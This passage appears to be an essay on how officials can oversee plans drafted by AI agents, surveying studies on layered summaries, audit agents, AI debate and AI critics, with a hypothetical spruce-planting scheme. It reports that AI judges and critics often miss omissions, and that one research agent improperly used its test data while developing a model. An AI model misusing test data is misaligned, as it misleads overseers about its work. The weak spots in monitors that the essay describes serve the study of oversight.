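In a layered summary of an AI-made plan, the approver can open any line to see the reasoning behind it, then open the reasoning to see the evidence in the agent's record. This can recover facts the summary dropped, but not facts the agent never had.

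Approvers will not open every line. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops in which people oversaw an AI system that graded tests. Most of them first tried to regrade every test and realized they could not finish. They then proposed focusing on tests where they expected mistakes, such as those with no points or full points, and on tests where too low a grade would make a student fail. An approver could similarly open the lines with extreme figures and those that describe irreversible steps.

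A second AI system can help search the record. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, analysis and version of its code. Scientists can ask a separate "audit agent" to trace a claim to its evidence or rerun an analysis. Scientists using audit agents found 14 times as many real errors as those who reviewed the work by hand. In one comparison, the people without an audit agent had only the paper and code, so part of the gain may come from the fuller record. Audit agents also found that the system had improperly used its test data while developing a model. The researchers went back to a version saved before the mistake and redid the affected work, which shows how reversibility and a detailed record can support each other.

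Attaching a written explanation to each plan seems to help less. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that explanations helped people only a little when the planner was less accurate.

Another option is to commission a separate summary for each group the plan affects. A forest plan might have one for herders, one for towns downstream and one for sawmills. Each writer starts from the full plan and ranks its effects by how much they matter to that group. A loss that ranks fortieth for the whole scheme, and so is left out of a ten-line summary, may rank first for the herders.

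The closest evidence comes from experiments on debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical development. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate between two AI systems, but it did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

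Guessing would score 50 percent, so even after the debate people did only slightly better than chance. Debates helped some AI judges but not others, so an official should be careful about asking a model to choose between competing summaries. Summaries for different groups may all be true, and then the approver still has to decide how much the herders' loss matters.

### AI critics that search for omissions

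An AI critic reads a plan and lists problems with it. An early study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), found that AI critics caught substantially more of the bugs that people had inserted into code than human contractors did. More recent tests have included omissions, which are much harder for critics to catch.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. For instance, Litvak removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all of their measures, and no system flagged the omission.

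GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, of which only about seven per paper matched a planted error. Litvak did not check whether the others were correct. A review cost 30 cents, but an approver who spent three minutes on each comment would need about two and a half hours per paper.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured the problem more directly in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes of medical consultations. They removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then asked AI judges to score the flawed and original versions against the transcript. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79 to 94 percent of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when one was missing, depending on how the judge worked. Rewording the instructions did not solve this. In another study they cite, doctors caught omissions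 about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to machines.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) suggests that omissions are harder to question than what is on the page, because a reviewer must first think of the missing item. Models can suggest missing items, but one large model suggested more than five wrong ones for each list it reviewed.

Fox and colleagues got better results by having the system first list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. Their most sensitive version flagged 36.9 percent of notes with omissions and 6.2 percent of complete notes. If it performed equally well on 100 plan summaries with a serious omission and 100 without, it would flag 37 of the first group and 6 of the second, so a flag would be worth investigating. But 63 of the 157 unflagged summaries, or 40 percent, would have a serious omission.

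To use this method on a plan, someone has to supply the list. It can include facts from the agent's own record, and others from villagers' comments and the history of earlier failures, such as where the workers will live and what happens in a drought. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models detect deletions much better when a placeholder marks each gap. A required line on an application form, such as "water supply in the driest month", could work the same way, because a critic can see when it is blank.

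A critic also needs to know about the plan's surroundings. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's AI reviewer, which checks every internal code change, does significantly better when it can see all the code rather than just the change. Similarly, a critic that reads only a farm plan will probably miss how the farm affects its neighbours.

AI critics seem to work best alongside human ones. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of scientific papers. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. But the AI reviewers often misunderstood the methods of particular subfields, which resembles a lack of local knowledge. Criticisms from pairs of AI reviewers also overlapped 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent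 for pairs of human reviewers. Three AI critics may therefore give a plan less varied criticism than a forester, a herder and an engineer would.

### A 10,000-hectare planting scheme

Suppose an agency uses an AI agent to plan 10,000 hectares of spruce on hills where 40 villages graze their animals. The trees will stand for eighty years, and a minister must approve the plan from a one-page summary. The table uses invented findings and times to illustrate how the approval arrangements differ.

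| Arrangement | What it might reveal | When | Minister's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI critic with a checklist | The plan has no estimate of losses to storms and beetles | Same day | 2 hours |
| Layered summary | The agent guessed the soil type on a third of the land | Same day | 1 hour |
| Summaries for different groups | Fences will block the route to summer pasture | Within a week | 1 hour |
| Village review | Some hollows have late frosts, and some springs dry up | 3 to 6 months | 4 hours |
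| Pilot on 200 hectares | Seedlings die on certain slopes | 3 years | 4 hours per stage |
| Species choice left to foresters | Little, though the foresters' skill improves the planting | Throughout | 1 day a year, for checks |
| Mixed forest on 1,500 hectares | How spruce and mixed stands differ after storms and droughts | Decades | Very little |

Starting with the quick checks makes sense because they produce questions for the slow ones. If a critic notices that the plan has no frost records, officials can ask the villagers about frost. If the villagers disagree, the agency can put some of the pilot plots on the disputed slopes.

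The village review takes little of the minister's time but a lot of the villagers'. If 50 people in each village attend one three-hour meeting, they spend 6,000 hours in total. Officials could reduce the time needed by asking each village only about its own land.

The pilot is good value here. If planting costs €3,000 per hectare and the seedlings die on a fifth of the land, planting everything at once wastes €6 million and the pilot wastes €120,000. The pilot delays the rest of the timber by three years, which matters little over an eighty-year rotation. Waiting would have been harder for the British ministers who approved the groundnut scheme during a shortage of fats.

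The mixed forest yields less timber than spruce. If a hectare produces 800 cubic metres of timber as spruce and 600 as mixed forest, the agency gives up 300,000 of a possible 8 million cubic metres, a little under 4 percent. In return, it keeps a source of seed from other species in case the spruce fails.

Even with all this, the minister won't know what a second crop of spruce would do to the soil, but the approval can require soil samples every ten years and a new decision before anyone replants. Whoever makes that decision will have eighty years of soil measurements and a mixed forest nearby for comparison.
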